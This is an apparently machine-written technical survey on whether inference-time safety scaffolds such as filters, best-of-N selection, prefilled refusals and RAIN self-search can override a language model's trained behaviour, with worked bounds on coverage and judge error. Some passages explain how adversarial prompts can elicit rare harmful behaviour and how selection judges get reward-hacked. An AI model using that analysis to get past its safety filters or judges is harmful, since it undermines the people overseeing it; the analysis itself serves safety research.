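# How far safety measures at inference time can override what a language model learned in training

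## What a safety scaffold can change in a finished model

A safety scaffold is any procedure that developers put around a finished language model (the underlying model) to make its output or actions safer without changing its weights, the billions of numbers learned in training. Examples include a filter that blocks harmful answers, a program that generates several answers and returns the safest, and a self-critique loop, in which the model answers, criticises its answer and rewrites it.

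*A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists the practical advantages of scaffolds as low cost, little need for labelled data, and the ability of many such methods to work on commercial models whose weights outsiders cannot access. It is less clear how much scaffolds can achieve. If a model never learned to behave safely in some situation, the scaffold has to either draw safe behaviour out of the model anyway or get that behaviour from another source.

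### From a prompt to a response

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one: a token with score z gets probability exp(z) divided by the sum of that quantity over all tokens. The model does nothing else. Separate software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. A response made of tokens y₁ to y_L therefore has, for a prompt x, the probability

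P(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_L | x, y₁, …, y_{L−1}).

Decoding is the process of picking tokens, and whoever runs the model chooses the rule for it. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, and top-k sampling first discards all but the k most likely tokens. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used k = 10 in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* Beam search extends several partial responses at once and keeps those with the highest total probability.

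The decoding rule can matter a good deal for safety. Suppose a model, given a request for burglary instructions, assigns 55% probability to an opening that leads to a refusal and 45% to one that leads to the instructions. With the same weights, the model refuses every time under greedy decoding but complies 45% of the time under plain sampling.

### What training does to the probabilities

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. It trains the model to predict the next token in a stretch of text. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the loss that training minimises as −E[log p(x_N | x₀, …, x_{N−1})], which is small when the model gave high probability to the actual next token. The result is a model of what people write, including text about breaking into houses. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*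 (2024) lists leaking private information and explaining illegal activities among the failings of such models. A model with no training beyond pretraining is also a poor assistant. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) describes such models repeating the user's question, inventing further questions, or adding background where the user wanted an answer.

Instruction tuning trains the model on pairs of requests x and good answers y, using much the same loss as pretraining, −E[log p(y | x)]. This makes an answer the likely continuation of a request. Developers usually follow it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which raises the probability of responses that people prefer. Safety training applies both methods to harmful requests, with refusals as the answers to imitate or reward.

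Tuning changes fewer of a model's token probabilities than one might expect. Lin and colleagues took answers from the tuned chat version of Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta, and checked how the untuned version ranked each token the tuned one had chosen. Over 1,000 requests, the untuned model ranked the same token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. The tokens that differed mostly concerned style and caution ("However", "cannot", "sorry"), and the differences shrank later in the answer. The comparison somewhat overstates how similar the models are, because the untuned model is given the tuned model's preceding text at every position. The remaining 7.8% is still about 23 positions in a 300-token answer where the untuned model would probably have chosen a different token.

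Safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a model's response to a harmful request. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, paired 330 harmful requests with harmful answers and measured, token by token, how far safety-trained models' probabilities had moved from those of their pretrained-only versions. The difference was much larger over the first few tokens than later. The chat version of Llama 2 began its response with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1% of the harmful requests. Those models are old now, but *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) describes most current safety training as still relying on the opening tokens in the same way.

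### What "did not learn" can mean

A disposition is what a model tends to do in a given kind of situation, expressed as the probabilities it gives to different responses. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) distinguishes what a system tends to do from what it can do, which is its capability. For example, a model may be able to write a refusal but almost never write one. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) uses a closely related notion, the "alignment prior", for the distribution over aligned and misaligned behaviour that a pretrained-only model draws on when a prompt casts it in a role.

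The role a prompt assigns can change the values a model expresses. *EigenBench* (2025) scored five commercial models on value alignment under each of five personas. The persona prompt explained 79% of the variance in the scores, and the choice of model explained the other 21%. None of the personas called for harmful behaviour, so the split doesn't carry over directly to safety, but it shows that much of what looks like a model's character can come from its instructions.

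If we treat a model's dispositions as probabilities, the claim that it "did not learn" to refuse burglary requests can describe different situations. The model may refuse three times in ten, so that the safe response is common but not dominant. Or it may refuse once in a hundred thousand tries, in which case a scaffold that samples until it gets a refusal will need about a hundred thousand samples on average. These cases differ in coverage, the probability that the underlying model already gives to the desired responses.

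The remaining possibility is that the model cannot tell safe from unsafe. It may refuse often or rarely, but whether it refuses does not depend on whether the request is harmful, so asking it to check its own work does little good. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports a possible example. Pretraining on only the safest text raised the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, from 38.8% to 43.8%. Both rates were measured after benign fine-tuning, which is further training on harmless data, in this case school mathematics. The paper's explanation is that a model that has never seen unsafe text does not learn how to respond to it. That is plausible, but attack success rates alone cannot show whether the model failed to recognise harm or recognised it and complied.

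A model can keep writing a harmful answer even when its internal state clearly distinguishes harmful from harmless text. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found this by inserting the tokens that normally open an assistant's turn into the middle of harmful answers and reading the model's internal state at that point. The distinction became clearer as the answer got longer. A scaffold can use this signal, but it has much less to use in a model whose internal states do not differ between harmful and harmless text.

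### Three ways to act on fixed weights

Suppose an underlying model usually complies when asked for detailed instructions on how to break into someone's house, a request taken from Qi and colleagues.

One kind of scaffold selects from several possible responses. In best-of-N sampling with N = 8, the model writes eight responses, a judge scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. The judge can be the model itself. In *RAIN* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2023), the model reads its own partial answer and chooses between "harmful" and "harmless", once with the options in each order, and the search backs up from text that scores badly. If two of eight responses to a request for burglary instructions are refusals, a competent judge will select a refusal, but if all eight give instructions, the user gets the vaguest set.

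A scaffold can also change the probabilities themselves by changing the context. The simplest way is to write the first words of the answer for the model. Qi and colleagues tested this on pretrained-only versions of Llama 2 and Google's Gemma, which had no safety training. Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests, and Gemma to 85.4%. Forcing the answers to begin "I apologize, but I cannot" cut those rates to 2.1% and 1.0%, while "I apologize" alone left both at about 14%. Refusals that begin with the longer phrase are common in ordinary text, and a pretrained-only model has learned to continue them. Lin and colleagues used a gentler method, a fixed prompt with a few example answers for the model to imitate. Self-critique loops also change the context, because the model reads the criticism before it rewrites its answer. A refusal of the burglary request can therefore be very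 rare under the bare prompt and likely under another, but whoever builds the scaffold has to find that other prompt and decide when to use it.

A scaffold can also add a component from outside the model. A separately trained classifier can read a request for help with a burglary and block it before the model sees it. A small safety-trained model can supply token probabilities to a larger one during decoding, as in *ALIGNBEAM* (2026). The final answer can then be safe even if the underlying model gives refusals almost no probability, but that safety comes from the classifier or the small model and is only as reliable as they are.

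Pan and colleagues sort these methods by whether they act before, during or after decoding. Sorting them by where the safe behaviour comes from is more useful here, though in many systems it has more than one source. In best-of-N sampling with an outside classifier as judge, for example, the underlying model generates the candidate responses, but the knowledge of harm used to choose among them comes from the classifier.

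### Harmless answers and good ones

Attack success rate counts only harmful answers, but a good response has to do more than avoid harm. A good response to the burglary request would decline, briefly say why, and perhaps suggest a locksmith in case the user has lost a key. The refusals that Maini and colleagues put into their training data roughly follow this pattern, with an explanation and, where it fits, an alternative.

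If the judge rejects everything the model writes, most systems return a fallback refusal, a fixed message such as "Sorry, I can't help with that." In one of Sam and colleagues' decoding methods, generation stops when the model produces a special token that marks harmful content, and the operator can replace the unfinished text with a default refusal. This is acceptable for the burglary request. But a homeowner who asks how burglars usually get in, so as to fit better locks, may set off the same judge and get the same message. Neither person receives harmful output, but the homeowner doesn't get a useful answer. A program that always printed the refusal would have an attack success rate of zero, even without a language model.

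A fall in attack success rate is not enough to show that a scaffold improved the model's behaviour without also knowing what the system returned instead and how it treated harmless requests. Maini and colleagues graded answers to harmless but sensitive-sounding requests as helpful compliance, unhelpful compliance, partial refusal or full refusal, and Sam and colleagues added a category for answers that the decoder had cut off. In *ALIGNBEAM*, opening every answer with a fixed refusal phrase did about as well on adversarial requests as one setting of the paper's own method, so the two differed mainly in over-refusal of harmless requests. The large drops that Qi and colleagues got from a forced apology are also drops in harmfulness only.

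### Two expectations

Some researchers expect scaffolds to change a model's behavior substantially, based on the superficial alignment hypothesis. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA* that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which style or format to use with users. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 chosen examples, and human raters judged its answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. Li and colleagues argued that if alignment only selects among things the model can already do, that selection should be possible at inference without new weights. The most direct support comes from Lin and colleagues, who found that strong pretrained-only models, given three worked examples and a system prompt, matched or beat their tuned counterparts on an evaluation that included safety.

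The original evidence on safety is thin. Thirteen of the 1,000 LIMA examples dealt with harmful requests, and the resulting model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. It did worse when that intent was implicit. The hypothesis was also vague enough that critics and supporters could use "knowledge" to mean different things. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) defined the complexity of a task, given a model, as the length of the shortest program that reaches a target score with access to that model. Under their definition, the hypothesis is that this length is small for many hard tasks. They found a program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, that raised a pretrained-only model's score on school mathematics to 72.2%. None of the three models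 they tested had scored above 29.6% unaided.

That favours the hypothesis, but it gives less support to the inference about scaffolds. Prompting alone brought modest gains, and higher scores required programs that contained training data or extra weights. One model that had only been pretrained needed a program of about five million bits to reach its best mathematics score. After post-training, programs longer than ten thousand bits made little difference, because training had made the same behaviour reachable with a much shorter program. None of the tasks concerned safety.

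Others, by contrast, expect unsafe tendencies learned early to persist under anything added later. Maini and colleagues write that "alignment is not unlearning". They argue that later training can remove superficial risks, while those absorbed early lie deeper in the model. Ji and colleagues propose a mechanism they call elasticity. Their idealised model treats training as compressing all the datasets together, and a little further training disturbs the fit to each dataset in inverse proportion to its size. If the pretraining data are a thousand times larger than the alignment data, the fit to the alignment data degrades about a thousand times faster than the fit to the pretraining data.

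Experiments partly support this view. Tice and colleagues pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in what their data said about AI systems, then gave them identical later training. On questions whose scenarios were covered by added stories of well-behaved AI, and with a prompt asking for good conduct, the model pretrained on many of those stories chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, against 34% for the model with ordinary data. But the model pretrained on extra stories of badly behaved AI also ended up better than the ordinary one after the later training, which would not be expected if the effects of pretraining simply persisted. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) complicate the view further in *Can Native Safety Travel?*. They had a small model with safety built into its pretraining correct an ordinary model's answers token by token. Benign fine-tuning then raised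 the ordinary model's attack success rate by 5.00 points, against 11.58 after standard safety training. Durable safety can therefore be added after pretraining, but this method changes the weights, which a scaffold cannot do.

Safety training mostly changes the opening tokens of a response. Lin and colleagues conclude from this that the untuned model was already nearly aligned, while Maini and colleagues conclude that the safety is brittle. Putting the same scaffold around different models would help test these views. If alignment only selects among responses the model could already produce, a scaffold with a competent judge should work almost as well on a pretrained-only model as on a safety-trained one. If tendencies learned early in training persist, the scaffold should help less as safe responses become rarer in the underlying model, and it should fall back on its fixed refusal more often.

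## What mathematics says about selecting from a fixed model

Scaffolds that only select are the easiest to analyse, because they can return only what the underlying model generated. The standard case is best-of-N, which draws N independent responses and returns the one the judge scores highest.

With a perfect judge, the outcome depends only on N and on p, the probability that a single response is safe. All N responses are unsafe with probability (1 − p)^N, so the user gets a safe one with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. If the model refuses the request for burglary instructions one time in five, sixteen samples contain at least one refusal with probability 97%. If it refuses one time in a hundred, the probability is 15%, and at one time in ten thousand it is 0.16%. Reaching 95% would take 14 samples in the first case, 299 in the second and about 30,000 in the third. For small p, the number needed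 to reach 95% is roughly 3/p.

An average over many prompts can hide the prompts where p is tiny. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model solved math problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would produce at least one correct answer for 96% of them. The measured solve rates imply only 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. An average attack success rate can hide the same kind of variation. A rate of 73% could come from a model that refuses each harmful request about a quarter of the time, which resampling would largely fix. It could also come from a model that always refuses about a quarter of the requests and never refuses the rest, in which case resampling would not help.

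### A judge that makes mistakes

Suppose the judge passes safe responses at rate s and unsafe ones at rate f. The scaffold returns one of the accepted responses at random, or a fallback refusal if the judge accepts none. The safe share of the accepted responses is then

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

N does not appear in this expression, so a larger sampling budget cannot improve the share of accepted responses that are safe. With s = 0.95 and f = 0.05, that share is about 83% when p is 0.2, 16% when p is 0.01 and 0.19% when p is 0.0001. The judge multiplies the odds of safe to unsafe by s/f, which is 19 here, so starting odds of 1 to 9,999 rise only to about 1 to 526. For nine in ten accepted responses to be safe at p = 0.0001, the judge could pass only about one unsafe response in 95,000. If s equals f, as it would for a model that judges its own answers and cannot tell safe from unsafe, the share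 stays at p, the same as without selection.

Iyengar calls this share the precision ceiling and proves how fast a scaffold approaches it. If a = ps + (1 − p)f is the chance that the judge accepts any one response, the chance of returning a safe one is the ceiling multiplied by 1 − (1 − a)^N. The formula gives these results for the same judge:

| Chance that one response is safe | Samples | Safe response | Unsafe response | Fallback refusal |
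|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 19% | 4% | 77% |
| 0.2 | 16 | 81% | 17% | 2% |
| 0.01 | 1 | 1% | 5% | 94% |
| 0.01 | 16 | 10% | 52% | 38% |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 0.01% | 5% | 95% |
| 0.0001 | 16 | 0.1% | 56% | 44% |

With one sample, the scaffold is an ordinary output filter, and at most about 5% of its outputs are unsafe however bad the underlying model is. Drawing more samples after a rejection raises both the chance of getting a safe response and the chance that the judge will accept an unsafe one. At p = 0.01, going from one sample to sixteen raises the rate of safe responses from 1% to 10% and the rate of unsafe ones from 5% to 52%. A builder who only wants to stop bad output should therefore have the scaffold refuse after the first rejection. Resampling makes sense when the goal is to get a good answer, and mainly if the model already produces good answers fairly often.

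Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found much the same trade-off in programming. Models wrote programs until one passed a limited set of tests, and a larger hidden set then checked whether it worked. A working program earned one point, and a faulty one that had passed lost a fixed number of points. With a penalty of four points, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four models in that comparison, even if computation were free. With a high enough penalty, the best number was zero. The models solved the easy problems within a few attempts, so later attempts went to hard problems, where a faulty program was more likely to pass. Some weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many attempts they made, because too few of their passing programs worked.

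The formula also applies to safety, but the numbers don't, because they come from code tasks with human-written tests. The formula doesn't account for how s and f depend on which model wrote the responses. Iyengar found that faulty programs written by more capable models passed the tests more often.

Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If three judges with these error rates erred independently, a majority vote would raise the safe share at p = 0.01 from 16% to 58%. In practice, a third of the wrong answers on one mathematics benchmark were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Iyengar proves that a majority vote lowers the ceiling when it multiplies the acceptance rate of bad answers by a larger factor than that of good answers. The judges met this condition on the mathematics benchmark but not on a set of science questions.

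Standard best-of-N has no acceptance threshold and simply returns the highest-scoring response. As N grows, the chance that this response is safe approaches the safe share among responses with the very highest scores. That share may be higher or lower than the safe share among all responses that a threshold would accept, depending on which kind of response the judge scores highest. Unless the builder adds a threshold, there is also no fallback refusal, so the scaffold returns the top-scoring response even when all N are unsafe.

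### Coverage and judge error in one bound

Most judges give a graded score, and quality often comes in degrees too. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, cover this case. They write π for the underlying model, r\* for the true quality of a response, which nobody observes directly, and r̂ for the judge's score. The scaffold's results are compared with those of some better model π\*. The coverage coefficient measures how far π\* lies from what the underlying model tends to write:

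C = E[π\*(y | x) / π(y | x)], averaged over responses y drawn from π\*.

A high coefficient means poor coverage. For example, let π\* be the underlying model restricted to its safe responses. Each safe response is then 1/p times as likely as before, so C is 1/p, or 5, 100 and 10,000 for the three models above. The quality of the judge enters as its mean squared error,

ε² = E[(r̂ − r\*)²], averaged over responses drawn from the underlying model.

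Huang and colleagues prove that for any selection algorithm, and any achievable C of at least 16, there is some true quality function and some judge with error ε² for which the algorithm falls short of π\* by at least

¼ × √(C × ε²).

Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1 and ε² is 0.0001, so the judge is typically off by 0.01. When C = 100, the guaranteed shortfall is 0.025, which hardly matters. Raising C to 10,000 increases the shortfall to 0.25, even though the judge's average error is unchanged.

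The bound grows as coverage falls because ε² is an average over what the underlying model usually writes. If safe responses have a total probability of one in 10,000, a judge can misscore every one of them by the full length of the scale and add only 0.0001 to its mean squared error. A judge that is very accurate on the model's ordinary output may therefore be useless for scoring the safe responses.

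This is a worst-case bound, however. Under the theorem, some judge with this error does this badly, but a judge with the same average error may do very well if its mistakes fall on unimportant responses. We therefore can't calculate a particular scaffold's shortfall from C and ε² alone.

For best-of-N there is also a guarantee. Up to a constant factor, and with quality on a scale from 0 to 1, the shortfall is at most

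C × log(1/ε) / N + √(N × ε²),

provided N is somewhat larger than C. The first term shrinks as N grows, since more samples make it likelier that a good response is among them. The second grows, because more samples also turn up more of the rare responses that the judge overrates. The best N balances the two, and the shortfall then scales with ε to the power 2/3 instead of with ε itself. For ε = 0.01 that means 0.046 against 0.01, before constants. Huang and colleagues show that this slower rate is a real property of best-of-N and not slack in their proof. They also construct cases with good coverage in which the shortfall grows like √(N × ε²), so a large N can ruin the result.

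Their own algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, limits how strongly it favours any response:

1. Draw N responses and score them.
2. Find a cutoff λ such that the weights max(0, (r̂ − λ)/β) average to one over the sample. The builder chooses β, and a larger β makes the algorithm more cautious.
3. Go through the responses in turn and accept each with a probability proportional to its weight.
4. Return the first one accepted, or one further sample if none is.

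With four scores of 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0 and β = 0.2, the cutoff is 0.3. The algorithm is then three times as likely to choose the first response as the second, and it never chooses the other two. If β is halved, it chooses only the first. Because the weights cannot grow with N, the guarantee holds however many samples the builder draws, and with the right β it matches the lower bound up to a constant. But the right β depends on C and ε, which a builder rarely knows. Even when the guarantee matches the lower bound, the shortfall can grow with √C, so the algorithm keeps oversampling from making results worse but does not remove the loss from poor coverage.

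In experiments, the choice of judge mattered more than the choice of algorithm. Huang and colleagues had Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, answer school mathematics questions with 8,192 samples each. With the weakest judge, best-of-N lowered the model's accuracy by 5.6%, while InferenceTimePessimism changed it by less than 1%. With the strongest, best-of-N raised it by 13.1% and InferenceTimePessimism by 12.4%. Across tasks, many of the differences between the two algorithms were not statistically significant. The researchers suspect this is because answers were either right or wrong, and under their theory a well-tuned best-of-N does nearly as well as possible in that case. The same applies to the burglary request if a response to it is either safe or not.

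Later selection methods have changed the details of these bounds. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) replaces the scores with comparisons between pairs of responses and picks a response, or a mixture of them, that compares well with the others. Its bound is still proportional to the judge's error times a measure of coverage. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) adds that the best selection rule depends on both the accuracy of the judge's scores and their spread across the candidates.

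### How far N samples can move the model

Best-of-N sampling can make a response at most N times as likely, no matter how the judge chooses, because the chance that a response appears among N draws is at most N times its chance of appearing in one. If the model refuses one time in ten thousand, choosing from sixteen samples can raise that rate to at most sixteen in ten thousand.

Researchers more often measure the change as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(new probability / old probability) over responses from the new distribution. Many papers had treated the KL divergence of best-of-N as exactly log N − (N − 1)/N. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula is only an upper limit. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. After a few samples, best-of-N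 almost always returns the good output, so further samples change little. The divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as N increases.

The KL limit is 1.84 for sixteen samples and 5.91 for a thousand. To make a model safe every time, a scaffold has to move it by at least log(1/p), which is 1.61 for p = 0.2, 4.61 for p = 0.01 and 9.21 for p = 0.0001. So whatever judge the scaffold uses, the limit rules out reliable safety with sixteen samples when p = 0.01, and even with a thousand when p = 0.0001. A move of 9.21 requires at least 27,000 samples, which is close to the estimate of 30,000 from simple counting.

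The small divergence is also part of the method's appeal. Beirami and colleagues point out that a model that has changed little has probably kept most of its abilities. This is a good trade-off when the model is already mostly safe.

### When more samples make the answer worse

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, define what goes wrong at large N. Their definition applies to selection methods with one setting, such as N, where raising the setting always raises both the average judge score and the KL divergence from the underlying model. Inference-time reward hacking occurs if there is a threshold beyond which the true quality falls below its value at the threshold while the judge's scores keep rising. They call the largest such threshold the hacking threshold.

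For example, let u be the percentile of a response's judge score among everything the underlying model writes, and suppose the response's true quality is u − u²⁰/2. Quality then rises with the judge's score over most of the range and drops to one half at the very top. This could happen if the judge gives its highest scores to responses that apologise at length and then supply the instructions. The average quality of the response that best-of-N selects is N/(N + 1) − N/(2(N + 20)), which is 0.48 for a single sample, peaks at 0.75 for eight, and falls to 0.57 for a hundred.

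Khalaf and colleagues prove that for best-of-N and similar methods the curve of true quality can turn at most once. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise, depending on whether true quality rises or falls with the judge's score at the bottom and the top of the range. They named the theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", which is stronger than what it proves, since a judge that stays accurate at the top never causes any. The useful consequence is that there is only one peak to look for. In terms of u, the best N for a true quality function r solves

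∫₀¹ r(u) × (1 + N ln u) × u^(N−1) du = 0.

Solving this requires true quality labels for a sample of responses, so someone needs access to a better judge at least once. The builder can also pick each response with probability proportional to exp(λ × score) instead of always taking the highest-scoring one.

One experiment used small judges trained to imitate a larger judge, whose scores stood in for true quality, on 800 prompts with 12,600 responses each. In some runs, quality rose and then collapsed as the number of sampled responses (N) grew, and tuning N or λ avoided the collapse. In others, the small judge disagreed with the larger one from the start, and the best choice was not to select at all. In a separate simulation, the judge was wrong only about the 5% of responses it scored highest. Softened selection still improved average quality by about 10% over plain best-of-N once N reached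 about fifty.

### Win rate instead of average quality

In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026), the second of whom also worked on the 2025 analysis, argue that the case against best-of-N rests partly on the choice of measure. Developers usually train judges on comparisons between pairs of responses, and a response may have no true numerical score to compare with the judge's. Multiplying all of a judge's scores by ten also changes its squared error but not which response best-of-N picks. Sriraman and Block therefore measure results by win rate, the probability that the scaffold's response beats a fresh one from the underlying model, with ties counting half. They measure the judge's error by how often it gets comparisons between pairs of responses wrong, again counting ties as half.

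By this measure, a well-tuned best-of-N is as good as any selection method can be, up to a logarithmic factor. Its shortfall has two terms. The first is about N times the judge's error rate. The second, the coverage term, is the share of the better model's behaviour that selection cannot reproduce if it can make no response more than about N times as likely. If the target is safe responses only and the cap on this increase is a factor of M, the coverage term is 1 − Mp, or zero if that is negative, where p is the fixed model's probability of giving a safe response. With M = 16, the term is 0 for p = 0.2, 0.84 for p = 0.01 and 0.998 for p = 0.0001.

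Too large an N still leads to reward hacking. Sriraman and Block offer a simpler remedy than InferenceTimePessimism. Their method draws N responses and returns a random one from the top N/M, so with N = 800 and M = 16 it picks from the top 50. Its guarantee does not get worse as N grows, but someone still has to choose M. Sriraman and Block also construct cases in which InferenceTimePessimism has a far worse win rate than their method.

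The two analyses measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. For safety, though, win rate can be a misleading target. Beirami and colleagues prove that best-of-N beats a fresh response at most N/(N + 1) of the time by the judge's scoring, which is 94% for sixteen samples. If the judge of harm is perfect and the model refuses the burglary request once in ten thousand tries, best-of-16 returns the least harmful of sixteen responses and can have a win rate of 94%, yet 99.8% of the responses it returns are still unsafe. When every response is either safe or unsafe, the two measures agree up to a constant factor, because all the unsafe responses tie. When harm comes in degrees, average true quality with a heavy penalty for serious harm seems closer to what a safety scaffold is meant to improve.

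The results so far assume that the judge is given. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) studies when a selector can learn from labelled examples which responses are good. Each training example contains a prompt, k responses from the underlying model and labels marking the acceptable ones. The method learns to compare two responses and then runs a tournament among the candidates.

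Hanneke and colleagues prove that, assuming the true rule is in a given set, a learner can succeed with a finite number of examples if and only if the set's "alignment dimension" is finite. Take d prompts, which need not all differ, and a pair of responses to each. The dimension is the largest d for which, whichever response one picks from each pair, some rule in the set accepts all the picked responses and rejects all the others. If every rule accepts whatever falls below some cutoff on one fixed scale of harmfulness, the dimension is zero, because when one rule accepts only the first response in a pair, no other rule accepts only the second. If any rule might be the true one, the dimension is infinite.

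This result also assumes coverage, meaning that the underlying model gives a good response with probability at least γ for practically every prompt. Then (1/γ) × log(1/δ) samples are enough to include a good response with probability 1 − δ. For γ = 0.0001 and δ = 0.05, that is again about 30,000 samples. Better labels can improve the judge, but they don't make the model more likely to give good responses.

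### Behaviour that becomes rare but stays possible

The results so far assume a fixed prompt, but in practice users choose it. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, show why a low rate of harmful output under ordinary prompts may not predict the rate under prompts chosen to elicit harm.

Their framework, behaviour expectation bounds, scores every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) for some behaviour, and a model's score is the average over what it writes. They treat the model as a mixture of two components,

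P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊,

in which the badly behaved component P₋ has a small weight α. Two assumptions do most of the work. The bad component must keep an average score of at most some negative number γ under every prompt. And its text must differ from that of the good component by a KL divergence of more than β per sentence.

A prompt changes the weights of the components in the way that evidence changes the odds of two hypotheses. Wolf and colleagues prove that for any positive α, however small, some prompt brings the model's average score to within ε of γ or lower. (ε here is only a tolerance and has nothing to do with the judge's error.) A prompt of

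(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

sentences is long enough. The weight α appears only inside a logarithm. With β = 5 and ε = 0.1, a weight of one in a million gives a length of 3.5 sentences. Making the bad component another million times rarer raises that to only 6.3.

Two common scaffolds do little better under the same assumptions. A fixed prompt that asks for good behaviour increases the length of the adversarial prompt needed to elicit bad behaviour, roughly in proportion to the fixed prompt's own length, under some further conditions on how the components differ. Best-of-N adds log N / β sentences even when the judge scores the behaviour perfectly, which is about half a sentence for sixteen samples and β = 5. A conversation is somewhat safer, because the model's own good replies count as evidence for the good component, which the user has to outweigh.

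The theorem depends on the assumption that the model is a mixture of two components. Nobody can extract these components from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 to behave badly and used it as a stand-in for the badly behaved one. Their main experiments tested agreeableness and further ones tested anti-immigration statements, both of which are quite different from dangerous instructions. In those tests the chat model's behaviour worsened with prompt length roughly as predicted, and a fixed aligning prompt delayed this by about one sentence. They also estimated β to be about five times larger for the safety-trained model than for its pretrained-only version. They conjecture that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out, and leave this as an open question.

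If the mathematical model roughly holds, a scaffold that cuts a harmful behaviour from one response in a hundred to one in a million improves what ordinary users see but adds only a little protection against someone who searches for the right prompt. A test on a fixed list of requests would detect the improvement but not the weakness. The result covers only scaffolds that always return one of the language model's own responses. If a scaffold instead refused whenever no response met a perfect judge's threshold, no prompt could get harmful text through. With a real judge, protection depends on whether a prompt can fool the judge as well as the model.

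With the sign of the score reversed, the proof also implies that a prompt can bring out a rare safe component, if that component stays safe under every prompt and is distinct enough. Prompting would then be far more efficient than selection when safe responses are rare, because selection needs a number of samples proportional to 1/p, while the length of the prompt grows only with log(1/α). For a weight of one in ten thousand, with β and ε as above, the prompt would need 2.6 sentences and selection would need 30,000 samples. The forced apologies that Qi and colleagues tried on pretrained-only models are consistent with this, since a few words made refusals common in models that rarely refused otherwise. But the user can always add more text to the context than the scaffold does, and the result about fixed aligning prompts implies that enough added text reverses the effect.

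### What the theorems leave open

A safe response remains possible under all of these results. A model never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so practically every text could appear, except under rules such as top-k sampling. With a perfect judge and unlimited samples, best-of-N would make any model safe. Training therefore limits selection through the number of samples needed and the judge's errors. These can still be hard limits in practice. A developer might pay for sixteen samples per request but not for 30,000, and no developer has a judge that passes only one unsafe response in 95,000 under pressure from hostile users.

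The bounds on N also assume that the scaffold draws whole responses independently, and a scaffold can do better by judging unfinished ones. Suppose a good answer requires two unlikely steps, each with probability 0.01. Sampling whole answers produces a good one about once in 10,000 samples. If a judge can recognise the first step, the scaffold can keep that partial answer and continue from there, which reduces the search to about 200 shorter samples. Beirami and colleagues report that choosing block by block generally gives a similar trade-off between reward and divergence with about a tenth of the samples. RAIN also searches over partial answers. The gain depends on whether the judge can tell early on how an answer will turn out.

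The selection bounds do not apply to a scaffold that adds its own text, such as a fallback refusal or words from a small safety-trained model. They also do not apply to a self-critique loop, because it changes the context. The loop's success depends on how likely a safe rewrite is once the criticism is in the context, and that probability can be high even when a safe response to the bare prompt has a probability of one in ten thousand.

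## Models that score and search their own output

By the formulas above, selection works if the underlying model produces safe responses often enough and the judge can tell them from unsafe ones. Li and colleagues tested both conditions in 2023 with RAIN, a method in which a single model writes the text and judges it. RAIN was the strongest early case for overriding training at inference, because it needed no outside judge of harm, training data or change to the weights.

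### How RAIN searches

RAIN builds an answer a few tokens at a time and explores several continuations before it keeps one:

1. Propose. The model samples several short stretches of text that could come next, and the program records the probability p of each.
2. Choose. The program follows the stretch with the highest v + 2u. Here v is the average score so far of texts that begin with that stretch, and u = p × √(visits to all the alternatives) / (1 + visits to this one). The second term favours stretches that are probable but little explored.
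3. Judge. The model rates the text so far as "harmful" (−1) or "harmless" (+1), and the program averages the scores from the two orders of the options.
4. Update. The program revises v and the visit count for every stretch on the path. It also makes a smaller revision to alternatives with a similar meaning, which a small separate text-comparison model identifies.
5. Rewind. The search goes back to where it started but keeps its records, and the next round can go deeper.
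6. Commit. Once the most visited first stretch scores well enough, or the rounds run out, that stretch becomes a permanent part of the answer and the search starts again from its end.

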